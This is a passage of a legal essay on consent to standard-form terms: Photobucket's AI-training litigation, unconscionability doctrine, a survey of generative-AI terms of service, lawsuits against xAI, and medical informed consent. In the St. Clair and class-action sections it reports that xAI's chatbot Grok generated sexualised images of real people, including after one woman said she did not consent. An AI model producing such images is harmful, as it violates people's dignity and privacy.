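Brimmer also ruled on standing, which requires plaintiffs in federal court to show an actual or imminent injury. He allowed the plaintiffs in this case to seek a court order against Photobucket but not damages. They had asked for up to $5,000 for each intentional violation, so the ruling removed most of the money at stake. He sent Ms. Hughes's claims to arbitration, except for a copyright claim that the arbitration clause did not cover, and paused the rest of the case until the arbitrator decides.

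Law360's *Pierce et al v. Photobucket, Inc* describes the suit as largely moving forward, while Bloomberg Law stressed that Photobucket had won a pause. Both are right, because three plaintiffs keep their right to go to court but have to wait. Brimmer has administratively closed the case, and either side can ask him to reopen it for good cause, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pierce v. Photobucket*. As of May 2026, Law360 listed no later ruling.

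Brimmer did not decide whether anyone had validly consented to the biometric clause. Ms. Hughes, who in his view accepted the document containing it, can still argue that the clause is unenforceable. Three of the plaintiffs live in Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from people's biometric identifiers and makes no exception for consent. If the act applies, what she agreed to makes no difference. Photobucket replies that the act expressly excludes photographs and that the company has not extracted any measurements from them. *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, a client alert from the law firm Olshan, suggests that Photobucket's whole procedure could count as an illegal "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make.

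### Whether Ms. Hughes agreed

Goldman thinks that Brimmer was wrong about Ms. Hughes. The 2008 terms also told users to review the agreement regularly, and Brimmer gave that wording no weight when he ruled on Pierce. Goldman considers two possible grounds for treating Hughes differently and finds neither persuasive. California law governed her terms while Colorado law governed Pierce's, and she had admitted receiving the emails. He also doubts that any reasonable consumer would keep checking the terms of a site 13 years after abandoning it, and complains that the court cited no evidence about what consumers do. The evidence supports Goldman, since hardly any software shoppers opened the licence even when they were about to pay. It is hard to believe that many people look up the terms of a service they have forgotten.

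Brimmer's reasoning has more merit than Goldman allows. People can agree in advance to a procedure for changing a contract, and can then be held to changes they never noticed. *Shutterfly User Must Arbitrate Ill. Biometric Privacy Claim* (Mayer Brown, 2020) reports that a federal judge in Illinois reasoned this way about a user of Shutterfly, a photo-printing company. In 2014 she accepted terms that allowed the company to post revisions on its website. Shutterfly added an arbitration clause in 2015, and the judge held her to it although she said she had received no notice. On this view, Ms. Hughes's silence in 2024 counted because of what she had accepted in 2006, which distinguishes her from the nephew with the horse. Photobucket had also emailed her a warning. And if no change could take effect without an active reply, Photobucket would have to store millions of abandoned albums indefinitely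 on terms from 2006.

But the Shutterfly customer, unlike Ms. Hughes, had kept using the service. The worry about abandoned albums is a good reason to let Photobucket close dormant accounts after fair warning. It does not justify selling their contents, because Photobucket could leave the photographs of anyone who did not answer out of any sale.

The emails are the better argument, but two recent Ninth Circuit decisions show that the law on email notice is unsettled. A week before the Photobucket ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2026) decided *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile*. Tile, which makes Bluetooth tracking tags, had emailed customers that anyone who used its apps or websites after November 26, 2023 would be agreeing to new terms. TechSpot reported that one plaintiff later found the email in her spam folder and another said she had never seen it. The court still accepted email notice followed by continued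 use as a way to change the terms. In *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, Goldman objects that the judges recognised that users' expectations are partly an empirical question, but avoided answering it because there was little evidence.

In August the same court reached the opposite result in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific*. The company had emailed an employee an arbitration agreement four times, but the evidence showed that he had never opened the messages. The judges held that staying in the job was not consent, according to Duane Morris' *You've Got Email* (2026). The company also cited an expired opt-out period, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Thermo Fisher may have hit "send"* explains that under California law this was not enough without notice and mutual assent.

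Neither decision is a binding precedent, and Ms. Hughes's case falls between them. Like the Tile customers, she was sent an email, and unlike Rickes, she admitted receiving it. But the Tile customers supposedly agreed by using the product afterwards, and she had used nothing since 2011. The only remaining basis for finding consent is that the opt-out period expired, and according to Goldman, California law governed her terms too. The emails may show that she had notice, but it is much harder to find anything she did that expressed agreement.

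### Whether old terms cover a new use

Even when a person has clearly accepted a company's terms, that may not settle whether the company can use their likeness in a new way. This question arose in *Fraley v. Facebook*, after Facebook introduced Sponsored Stories in January 2011. When a member pressed "Like" on a company's page, Facebook could show the member's friends an advertisement for that company with the member's name and profile picture. Angel Fraley said that she "liked" Rosetta Stone's page to get a free demonstration of its language software, and that Facebook then showed her name and picture in an advertisement for the company.

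She and others sued under California's right of publicity statute, which gives people control over commercial uses of their identity. Facebook replied that they had consented through its terms, which gave it permission to use members' names and profile pictures in connection with commercial or sponsored content, subject to their privacy settings. The plaintiffs answered that they had joined before Sponsored Stories existed and that no setting let them opt out of it altogether. In December 2011 Judge Lucy Koh, who later ruled in the LinkedIn case, refused to dismiss the publicity claim because whether the members had consented to this use was a disputed question of fact. Facebook settled for $20 million before a trial could decide that question, and in 2013 another judge approved payments of $15 to each person who filed a claim. Facebook also agreed to revise its terms and give members more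 control.

Facebook's terms mentioned names, pictures and sponsored content, but Koh still would not assume that they covered the new advertisements. Ruth's company would have a harder time because its clause is vaguer. A company can avoid this difficulty by describing the new use explicitly, as Photobucket did in 2024. It then has to get people to agree to that use, and Photobucket ran into trouble doing so for accounts that nobody had opened in a decade.

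### People in other people's photographs

Mr. Hughes had even less say than the dormant users because he had no account to delete and so could not opt out. Ms. Hughes could license her rights as a photographer, but she could not consent on his behalf to a company measuring his face. The lawsuit also seeks to represent everyone else in his position.

The same problem arose in January 2019, when IBM released a collection of nearly a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with descriptions of the people in them, to help reduce bias in facial recognition. Price (2019), in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*, reported that neither the photographers nor the people pictured had expressly consented.

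Photobucket makes its users responsible for getting any permission they need from the people in their pictures. This rule is sensible for posting photographs but much less adequate for AI training. A friend who said in 2008 that she didn't mind being in an online album was not asked about biometric data, and the user could not have asked her because the company had no such plan yet.

Photobucket has since given up the plan, at least in its published policies. In the April 2026 version of its *Biometric Information Privacy Policy* (2026), it denied selling or profiting from what users upload, and in August it added that it does not use their photographs or videos to train AI. In its current *Terms of Use* (2026), it promises never to do so. But pictures that were public before February 2024 may still be subject to the licence terms in force when the user uploaded them, and Photobucket can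 revise its terms again after giving notice. The promise protects Mr. Hughes better than any opt-out would, because he does not have to do anything, but he may not be able to enforce it. Brimmer did not make him arbitrate because the contract was not made for his benefit, and Photobucket could use the same reasoning against him if it broke the promise.

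## Unconscionability, from Williams v. Walker-Thomas to AI terms

Judge Brimmer held that Ms. Hughes had accepted Photobucket's 2024 terms, but she can still argue that the biometric clause is unconscionable. To do so, she would concede that she has a contract with Photobucket and ask the arbitrator not to enforce part of it. American lawyers usually trace the modern doctrine to Williams v. Walker-Thomas, a dispute over a stereo.

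### A stereo on credit

Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods in instalments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company in Washington, D.C. She was separated from her husband and supported seven children on $218 a month in public assistance. The company's printed form made each purchase a lease, so the company owned the item until she had paid for it. An obscure clause spread each payment across all the items she still owed money on, in proportion to what she owed on each. In April 1962 she bought a stereo for $514.95 while she still owed $164 on earlier purchases. She soon fell behind, and the company tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

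The clause was harsher than it looks because it spread each payment across all of Williams's outstanding debts to the company. After buying the stereo, she owed about $679. If she had then paid another $500 and the company had applied it to her oldest debts first, the first $164 would have paid off everything except the stereo. Under the clause, only about $121 of the $500 would have gone towards the older goods. She would still have owed $43 on them, and the company could still have taken the beds.

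The local courts ruled for the company. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the federal appeals court held that those courts could refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. He described unconscionability as the absence of meaningful choice for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. A court should ask whether the buyer had a reasonable opportunity to understand the terms, or whether the seller had hidden the important ones in "a maze of fine print". Wright sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether this clause was unconscionable. Judge John Danaher dissented, pointing out that people on public assistance may need credit, and that shops that lend to them take a risk and will want some protection.

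### Procedure and substance

Two years later the law professor Arthur Leff gave the two halves of Wright's formula the names lawyers still use. Procedural unconscionability concerns how one side got the other's agreement, for instance by pressure or hidden wording. Substantive unconscionability concerns the effect of the term itself. Most American courts require some of each.

In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), California's Supreme Court explained how courts should weigh unfair bargaining and harsh terms together. Two employees had to sign a form that sent their wrongful dismissal claims to arbitration and limited what they could recover, while their employer remained free to sue them in court. The court applied a sliding scale: the harsher a term is, the less evidence of unfair bargaining a court needs, and vice versa. Because the employees could not have the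 job without signing and the terms were very lopsided, the court refused to enforce any of the arbitration agreement. It also remarked that an employer has little reason to leave out an illegal clause if the worst a court will do is delete it.

The Supreme Court of Canada put the test differently in *Uber Technologies v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app and earned roughly C$400 to C$600 a week. Uber's standard terms required him to arbitrate any dispute in the Netherlands, and starting an arbitration cost about US$14,500 in fees. The majority's test required unequal bargaining power and a resulting improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly favours the stronger side or unduly burdens the weaker, and they found both. They did not require proof that Uber had knowingly taken advantage of Heller, so a company that copies its terms from a template can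 lose even if it did not mean to exploit anyone. Justice Russell Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but on grounds of public policy. He objected that the majority's test would make standard-form contracts less certain.

### Blanket assent and its critics

Under the doctrine of unconscionability, terms can bind people who have not read them, but courts can refuse to enforce the worst ones. Wright supported his ruling by citing the section on unconscionability in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Its chief drafter was Karl Llewellyn, whose idea of blanket assent fits the NameDrop students well. On Llewellyn's account, the parties to a form contract actually agree on the few terms they discuss, such as the price, and on the general type of transaction. The customer also gives blanket assent to the rest of the form, provided that its terms are not unreasonable or indecent and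 do not undercut what the parties discussed. For example, if a company advertises a private photo album, a term allowing it to sell the photographs would undercut the privacy it advertised.

Randy Barnett defends form contracts more boldly in *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002). He imagines asking a friend to write down a request and seal it in an envelope, and promising to do whatever the friend wrote. The promise seems genuine even though he doesn't know what he has promised to do. Barnett argues that a customer who clicks "I agree" has likewise chosen to be bound by terms she has chosen not to read, and that a court that ignores her choice disrespects it. He accepts that her click does not cover radically unexpected terms. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, contains a similar rule. A term is not part of the contract if the company had reason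 to believe that the customer would have refused the form had she known the term was in it.

The envelope example is persuasive largely because a friend does the writing. A company's lawyers write its terms to protect the company, and they owe the customer none of the care that makes it safe to promise a friend anything.

Margaret Jane Radin attacked the whole approach in *Boilerplate* (2013). She argues that lawyers have kept the language of agreement while requiring less and less actual agreement, replacing consent first with assent, then with mere notice of the terms, and finally with a chance to have found them. Her political objection is that a company replaces public law with its own rules when it uses millions of contracts to remove rights that legislatures give everybody, such as access to the courts. Radin would have judges consider what kind of right a term takes away and how many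 people lose it, as well as the quality of each person's consent.

Omri Ben-Shahar replied in a 2014 review that boilerplate often benefits customers, because a company that saves money through its terms can charge less. This is a fair point about a cap on liability for lost files, but it is less convincing about likeness, because a cheaper subscription does not obviously compensate someone for appearing in an advertisement for something they despise.

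Barnett and Radin would probably both reject Ruth's shampoo advertisement. They disagree about terms such as arbitration clauses, which are so common that a customer can hardly call them unexpected. Barnett's limit has a serious weakness here, because a term stops being unexpected once enough companies use it. If every AI company took a licence to its users' faces, the licence would become harder to challenge, even though users had not agreed to it any more fully.

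### What the terms of AI tools contain

One-sided terms are already common in generative AI. Newman and Sawicki studied the terms of 86 products, drawn from a list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. They excluded products that had closed and those that did not fit the study, such as cloud infrastructure. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two people coded each set, and Newman and Sawicki settled any differences. The table shows the results most relevant to users' control over their uploads and their chances of challenging a company.

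| Term found by Newman and Sawicki | Tools |
|---|---|
| Non-exclusive licence to what users submit | 73 of 86 (84.9%) |
| Licence is perpetual | 33 of 73 (45.2%) |
| Licence is irrevocable | 38 of 73 (52.1%) |
| Licence is transferable | 31 of 73 (42.5%) |
| Licence covers any business activity, or has no stated limit | 32 of 73 (43.8%) |
| Arbitration clause | 47 of 86 (54.7%) |
| Waiver of class actions | 44 of 86 (51.2%) |
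| Changes allowed without the other side's agreement | 83 of 86 (96.5%) |

Only five of the 73 licences restricted the provider to serving the user who submitted the material. A provider does need some permission to copy a picture that a user has asked it to edit, and a non-exclusive licence leaves users free to use their own material. A class waiver prevents users from suing as a group, which is often the only affordable way to pursue small losses. Arbitration clauses and class waivers were less common than in an earlier study of other online terms, which found them in about two thirds of its sample. Most of the arbitration clauses also left some claims to the courts, usually small claims or intellectual property disputes. The change clauses were less favourable to users. The terms of 76 tools expressly allowed the provider to make changes, and 47 required no meaningful notice.

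Newman and Sawicki coded terms about copyright and disputes but not clauses about faces or voices, so their figures cannot show how many AI companies claim a right to imitate their users. In one of their examples, a photographer called Lynn takes a portrait of a famous musician and uploads it to the image generator Midjourney for editing. Midjourney's terms give it a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence that includes the right to make new works from the portrait. Newman and Sawicki conclude that the company could put the picture on its front page or let other users build images from it. Lynn has lost control of her photograph, but she cannot license the musician's right of publicity any more than Ms. Hughes could consent for Mr. Hughes.

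Many companies make the user responsible for this problem. Of the 72 tools that required promises about rights, half made users promise not to infringe anyone's intellectual property, and Newman and Sawicki note that such promises often extend to rights of publicity. Of all 86 tools, 75 required users to cover some of the provider's losses. Under terms like these, Lynn may have unknowingly promised that the musician had no objection, and may have to pay if the musician sues.

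### A perpetual licence to a face

Suppose Ruth's terms had included an explicit clause: "You grant us a perpetual, irrevocable, transferable, royalty-free licence to generate, publish and sell images of your face for any purpose." She still joined by pressing a button above a line of small print. If she sued over the shampoo advertisement in California and the company relied on this clause, a court would look first at how the company obtained her agreement.

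Ruth could not negotiate, which counts slightly toward procedural unfairness. The company would answer that nobody needs a photo-sharing service and that she could have joined another. This answer has some force, because she was under far less pressure than an employee who needs a job. It would be weaker if the company had added the clause after she had stored ten years of family pictures there. Surprise is her stronger argument. The company put an extraordinary permission in a document that hardly anyone opens, behind a link she had no reason to follow. If it had shown her the clause on a separate screen, with a generated picture of her as an example, this argument would be much weaker.

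The court would then consider what the clause does. The licence's duration is hard to defend, because Ruth could close her account the next day and the company could still sell her likeness when she was eighty. Because the company can transfer the licence, she cannot know who will hold it. She might trust a small photo service but loathe the advertising network that later acquires the licence. "Any purpose" would include political endorsements and sexual images. Ruth gets only free storage in return, which the company can presumably withdraw whenever it likes, even though she cannot revoke the licence.

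Under *Armendariz*, a company may defend a one-sided term by showing a reasonable commercial need for it. Ruth's company needs to copy and display the photographs she uploads, but not to create new ones. It could fairly argue that an advertiser who has paid for a campaign should not have to pull it because a member changes her mind overnight. That might justify a licence with a fixed end date for one campaign that Ruth has approved, but it falls far short of justifying this clause.

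On the sliding scale, Ruth has a moderate procedural case and a very strong substantive one, and she should win. She would probably win in Canada too, since she had no bargaining power and gave up lifelong control of her face for an online album. Neither result is certain, because courts have little experience of such clauses. She might also win only in part. California's statute lets a judge limit an unconscionable clause instead of striking it out, so the company could ask for a shorter licence covering ordinary advertising. Ruth would then be bound by a term written by the court, which she had never seen.

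The date of the contract could also hurt her. American courts judge unconscionability by the circumstances at the time the contract was made. In 2012, a broad licence to "adapt" a member's pictures might have seemed to cover little more than cropping them, so a company relying on the clause today can argue that it was harmless when she accepted it. Her better reply is that a clause understood that narrowly in 2012 does not cover what the company is doing now.

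### The same clause in Europe

European consumer law would make Ruth's case easier. Under the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between them to the consumer's detriment. Ruth would not have to show pressure or surprise separately. The clause would count as not individually negotiated because the company wrote it in advance and she could not influence it.

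The EU's Court of Justice explained the test in *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage. To find an imbalance, a national court compares the consumer's position under the term with her position under the law that would apply without it. Without the term, Ruth's company would generally need her permission to sell pictures of her, so she is much worse off with it. To assess good faith, the court asks whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. It seems unlikely that Ruth would have agreed to this one, at least without payment.

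The company's best defence is that the directive exempts the main subject of the contract and the adequacy of the price from review for fairness. It could argue that Ruth grants the licence in exchange for free storage, so the licence counts as the price. But the exemption applies only to terms in plain, intelligible language, and the Court of Justice requires that the consumer be able to work out a term's economic consequences for her, not just that the term be grammatically correct. A company that advertised free photo sharing and mentioned the sale of faces only in its terms would struggle to meet that standard.

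If the clause is unfair, it does not bind Ruth, and the rest of the contract continues without it. The Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that courts may not rewrite an unfair clause into something milder, because companies would keep using unfair terms if judges would repair them. Consumer groups can also challenge terms before anyone has suffered harm. In 2018 the French group UFC-Que Choisir persuaded a Paris court to strike down more than 250 clauses in Twitter's terms, including its broad licence over users' content.

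The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. An influencer who uploads the same selfie for business may therefore have to rely on national contract law, although she has more to lose commercially if a company can generate images of her face without paying her.

### St. Clair and xAI

A dispute between the conservative commentator Ashley St. Clair and Elon Musk's company xAI shows that terms can affect a case about a person's likeness even when they give no permission to use it. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days (Nolan, 2026, *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex, is taking…*). St. Clair alleges that Grok made degrading pictures of her after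 she publicly told it she did not consent. According to the television station KEYT, she also alleges that Grok undressed her in photographs taken when she was 14. Her lawyers at C.A. Goldberg sued in a New York state court on January 15, 2026, and the case quickly moved to federal court.

xAI responded by suing her in Texas for $75,000. It argued that she had accepted terms requiring her to bring any dispute there, and that she had broken them by suing in New York. The company's contract claim was about where she could sue, and did not depend on her having permitted the images. St. Clair replied that the terms were irrelevant, because she was complaining about pictures that other people had made of her and not about her own use of the service, Nolan reports. There is something to this. A woman with no account could have suffered exactly the same harm, and xAI could not have told her where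 to sue.

The argument did not keep St. Clair's case in New York. On June 23 the federal court there enforced the clause, and she had conceded that she had seen the terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint to bind* (2026). She petitioned the federal appeals court in New York to intervene. In July, in the latest reported ruling in her case, the trial judge refused to delay the transfer because she had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). She has also asked the Texas court to dismiss xAI's own suit, which she calls "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026). xAI wants that suit to continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. The rulings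 so far have not decided whether xAI wronged her.

Unconscionability is hard to argue against a clause of this kind. Suing in a distant American court is inconvenient, but much less burdensome than paying US$14,500 to begin an arbitration in the Netherlands. Newman and Sawicki cite a study of 658 reported decisions in which federal courts enforced such clauses 88% of the time. Anthony Trupia called X's Texas clause unconscionable, and the court still enforced it (Counsel Stack, *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al*, 2026), but that ruling is weak evidence because he filed nothing to oppose the transfer.

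Austin Skaggs, who sued xAI for allegedly disclosing what users typed into Grok, did better by arguing that he never received notice of the terms, rather than that they were unfair. In August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed. The sign-up page had a black background, and the notice was in small grey type at the bottom, away from the buttons. Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, calls the defects easily avoidable. That limits how much the ruling helps anyone else, because xAI can move the notice up the page without changing the terms.

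Goldman also describes *Trimble v. Entrata*, decided two days earlier, in which a tenant challenged the terms of a website for paying rent. The company could change its arbitration clause at will, and users automatically accepted any new version by visiting the site. A majority of the federal appeals court held that, under Maryland law, the company had therefore promised nothing in return, and refused to send the case to arbitration. Newman and Sawicki found clauses letting the company change the terms in nearly all the AI tools they examined. If other courts follow *Trimble*, those clauses could undermine the arbitration clauses in the same terms.

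A proposed class action over Grok's images shows that fairer terms do not help people who were never offered any. xAI said that three of the plaintiffs had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices of new terms and kept using X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* (2026). Their lawyers answered that one of them had joined in 2009 under terms that did not mention future revisions. The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor, and nobody alleges that she used X. The judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

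### Reviewing terms one by one or banning them

A court can find a clause unconscionable only after somebody sues. By then the company has usually published the pictures, and other people may have saved them. A finding of unconscionability removes the company's defence that Ruth gave permission, but to get compensation she must still prove another claim, such as a breach of her right of publicity. Even if she wins, the company may keep using the same clause against members who have not sued.

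Arbitration makes such cases rarer. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule that treated many class waivers in consumer contracts as unconscionable. A company can also write its terms so that the arbitrator decides whether the arbitration agreement itself is unconscionable. Even if Ruth is right about the licence to her face, she may never get a public ruling that helps other people.

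Most of courts' experience with unconscionability involves prices and dispute clauses, which judges can assess because they have a rough idea of what goods cost and what a fair hearing involves. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a New York judge found it unconscionable to sell a freezer worth at most $300 for $900 before credit charges. Judges have no comparable figure for the face of someone who has never sold it, and many would hesitate to say how long a licence to use it should last.

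A legislature can avoid these problems by declaring a particular clause void in advance. Congress did this in 2016 for clauses in form contracts that forbid customers to post honest reviews, and New York and California have done it for some contracts that allow digital replicas. Everyone gets the protection, including people who would never hire a lawyer, and companies know which clauses they may not use.

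Newman and Sawicki favour voiding some one-sided terms but doubt that this is enough, citing research showing that unenforceable terms can still deter people from asserting their rights. Experiments by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suggest that this happens because many people assume courts will enforce contracts as written. A member who sees "irrevocable" in her terms may never ask whether that is true. Newman and Sawicki therefore suggest penalties for companies that use such terms, especially several at once. Penalties would also address the concern in *Armendariz* that a company loses nothing by including them.

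Bans have drawbacks too. Legislators have to describe a clause before they can forbid it, so a company told not to write "perpetual" can write "99 years". A broad ban may also block deals that people want. A retired actor with good advice might gladly sell lasting rights to his face for enough money to live on, and it would be odd to forbid that sale to protect Ruth from a line of small print.

A narrower rule would avoid most of that difficulty. It could void any licence to generate a person's likeness that a company obtains through standard-form terms, unless the person separately approves a described use for a limited time. The actor could still negotiate his sale, and Ruth could still agree to a particular advertisement. Courts would still need unconscionability for clauses nobody thought to ban, much as the European directive combines a general test with a list of suspect terms. But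 Ruth would no longer have to find a lawyer and persuade a judge that a permanent licence to use her likeness is unfair.

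## Informed consent in medicine, from Canterbury v. Spence to biobanks

Judge Wright, who wrote the opinion in *Williams*, also sat on the panel that decided *Canterbury v. Spence* in 1972. In the furniture case, he asked whether the buyer had a reasonable opportunity to understand the terms. In the medical case, the panel went further and required a doctor to tell the patient about the risks that mattered. That duty is central to informed consent, the medical and research standard that requires capacity, disclosure, understanding and a voluntary decision. Most sign-up screens would fail this standard. But patients often misunderstand what they sign too, which raises the question of which parts of the standard AI companies should have to meet.

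### Two undisclosed risks

In February 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist at the FBI, had an operation for pain between his shoulder blades. The surgeon, William Spence, removed part of a vertebra. He had not told Canterbury that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". She signed a consent form only after the operation. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. At the trial nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that mentioning the risk was bad practice because it might put patients off surgery they needed.

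The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide, but in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), Judge Spottswood Robinson of the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial. Most American courts that had considered the question required doctors to disclose only what their colleagues customarily disclosed. Robinson doubted that any real custom existed, and suspected that medical witnesses would present their own opinions as one. He also reasoned that a surgeon needs medical training to know how often an operation causes paralysis, but not to know that a young man with a sore back would want to hear about that risk.

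Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, gave birth in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in 1999. Women with diabetes tend to have large babies, whose shoulders can get stuck after the head has emerged. Montgomery's risk of this emergency, called shoulder dystocia, was 9–10%. When it occurred in births to diabetic mothers, the risk of nerve damage in the baby's arm was about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from lack of oxygen was below 0.1%. Montgomery's son suffered both the nerve damage and cerebral palsy.

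Montgomery had told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but McLellan did not mention the risk of shoulder dystocia. McLellan testified that if she raised it with patients, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in their interests. The Scottish courts ruled for the health board, largely because responsible doctors would also not have mentioned the risk.

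In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), seven judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The Scottish courts had considered the tiny risk of grave injury to the baby, whereas the Supreme Court considered the much larger risk of the emergency itself, which could also injure and terrify the mother. The result depended partly on which event the judges treated as the risk. An AI company has a similar choice when it describes training. It can tell Ruth that the model is very unlikely to reproduce her face by accident, or that her photographs will help build a product that can put anyone's face in an advertisement. Both statements may be true, but probably only the second would make her hesitate.

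McLellan's explanation also damaged her case. By saying that patients would choose differently if she told them about the risk, she gave strong evidence that the risk mattered to them. The same reasoning would apply to a company that leaves a use of people's likeness or data off its sign-up screen because it expects them to refuse.

### The material-risk test and its exceptions

Robinson called a risk material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. He did not require doctors to discuss every remote possibility, or dangers such as infection that most people already know about. The UK Supreme Court added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it.

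The judges took this addition from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). The patient was already blind in one eye, and her surgeon did not warn her that an operation on it carried a risk of about 1 in 14,000 to her good eye. Few people would worry about odds like that, but she stood to lose all her sight. For this reason, the Supreme Court said that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. That also depends on how badly the harm would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefit, and what alternatives she has.

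Under the older professional-practice test, a doctor was normally not liable if a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed no more. A similar test would protect an industry whose companies all keep quiet about the same thing. Under the material-risk test, a company could stop explaining a use once its users actually knew about it, but it could not defend its silence by showing that its competitors were silent too.

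Doctors have kept some control over what patients are told. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that professional practice determines which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to discuss. American states remain divided over whether doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would want to know or those that a reasonable doctor would disclose.

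Both *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* allow a doctor to treat an unconscious patient in an emergency. They also let doctors withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, but not merely because she might refuse the treatment. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor also need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that she would rather not hear them.

This last exception gives some support to the right not to know that Chomanski and Lauwaert defend. The judges compared such a patient to someone who ignores the leaflet in a box of medicine, which sounds much like Ruth. But a doctor or pharmacist has usually chosen the medicine for the person who throws away the leaflet. And a patient who says "please don't tell me" has told the doctor something about her wishes, whereas Ruth told the company nothing by leaving a link unopened.

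Both lawsuits were for negligence, so a patient could win only if the doctor's silence had caused harm. Under *Canterbury*, the patient must show that the undisclosed risk occurred and that a prudent person in the same position would probably have refused the treatment if warned. Robinson chose this objective test because he distrusted what an injured patient would say with hindsight. The British judges asked what Montgomery herself would probably have done. On either approach, a patient who comes through unharmed has no claim for negligence, however badly her doctor informed her, so negligence law does not address many cases of morally doubtful consent.

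### Authorising a treatment and signing a form

The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp distinguished two senses of "informed consent" in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). The first is an autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The second is consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system.

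A patient who signs a witnessed consent form without understanding it may have met the rules without authorising anything. A mature 15-year-old may understand and authorise her own operation, but the hospital may still need a parent's signature. Faden and Beauchamp accept that institutions need workable rules and cannot examine every patient's state of mind. They still think the rules should aim at autonomous authorisation and be judged by how often they achieve it.

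Someone who authorises an operation also takes some responsibility for it and gives the surgeon a permission he would otherwise lack. A patient who assumes the doctor has already decided, and signs because a nurse hands her a pen, has only gone along with the plan. Many people probably click "Join" in the same way, because the website requires it. Ruth's company can show at most that her click met the rules for forming a contract.

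### What patients understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants or their guardians to estimate how many understood each part of what they had agreed to.

| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
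| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Participation was voluntary | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| The treatment might not succeed | 62.4% |
| Placebos | 53.3% |
| Random assignment to treatments | 52.1% |

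Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. The figures had not improved in 30 years, despite the guidelines researchers wrote during that time.

Understanding varies widely around these averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested participants with questionnaires. Understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary, and only 7% of all participants understood the side effects. In an Argentine study of 105 rheumatology patients, 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on the test.

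These figures probably understate what people knew when they agreed. Most of the questionnaires relied on memory, and one team tested some participants up to five years after they had consented. But forgetting matters too, because a participant who doesn't remember that she can leave a trial may stay when she would rather leave.

Patients can also understand a good deal without reading anything. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* surveyed 298 women who had obstetric or gynaecological surgery at an Ethiopian hospital. Only nine (3%) had read the consent form, not much better than the rate for online terms, yet 94% knew why they needed the operation. They knew much less about what could go wrong, and 70.5% did not know the risks of the anaesthetic. Presumably someone had explained the reason for surgery to most of them but the anaesthetic to far fewer.

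### How much understanding consent requires

Tam and colleagues estimated that about a third of trial participants did not understand the risks. If consent is valid only when people understand all the material information, a good deal of medical research goes ahead without valid consent. Some bioethicists accept that conclusion, while others think it shows that the requirement is too strict.

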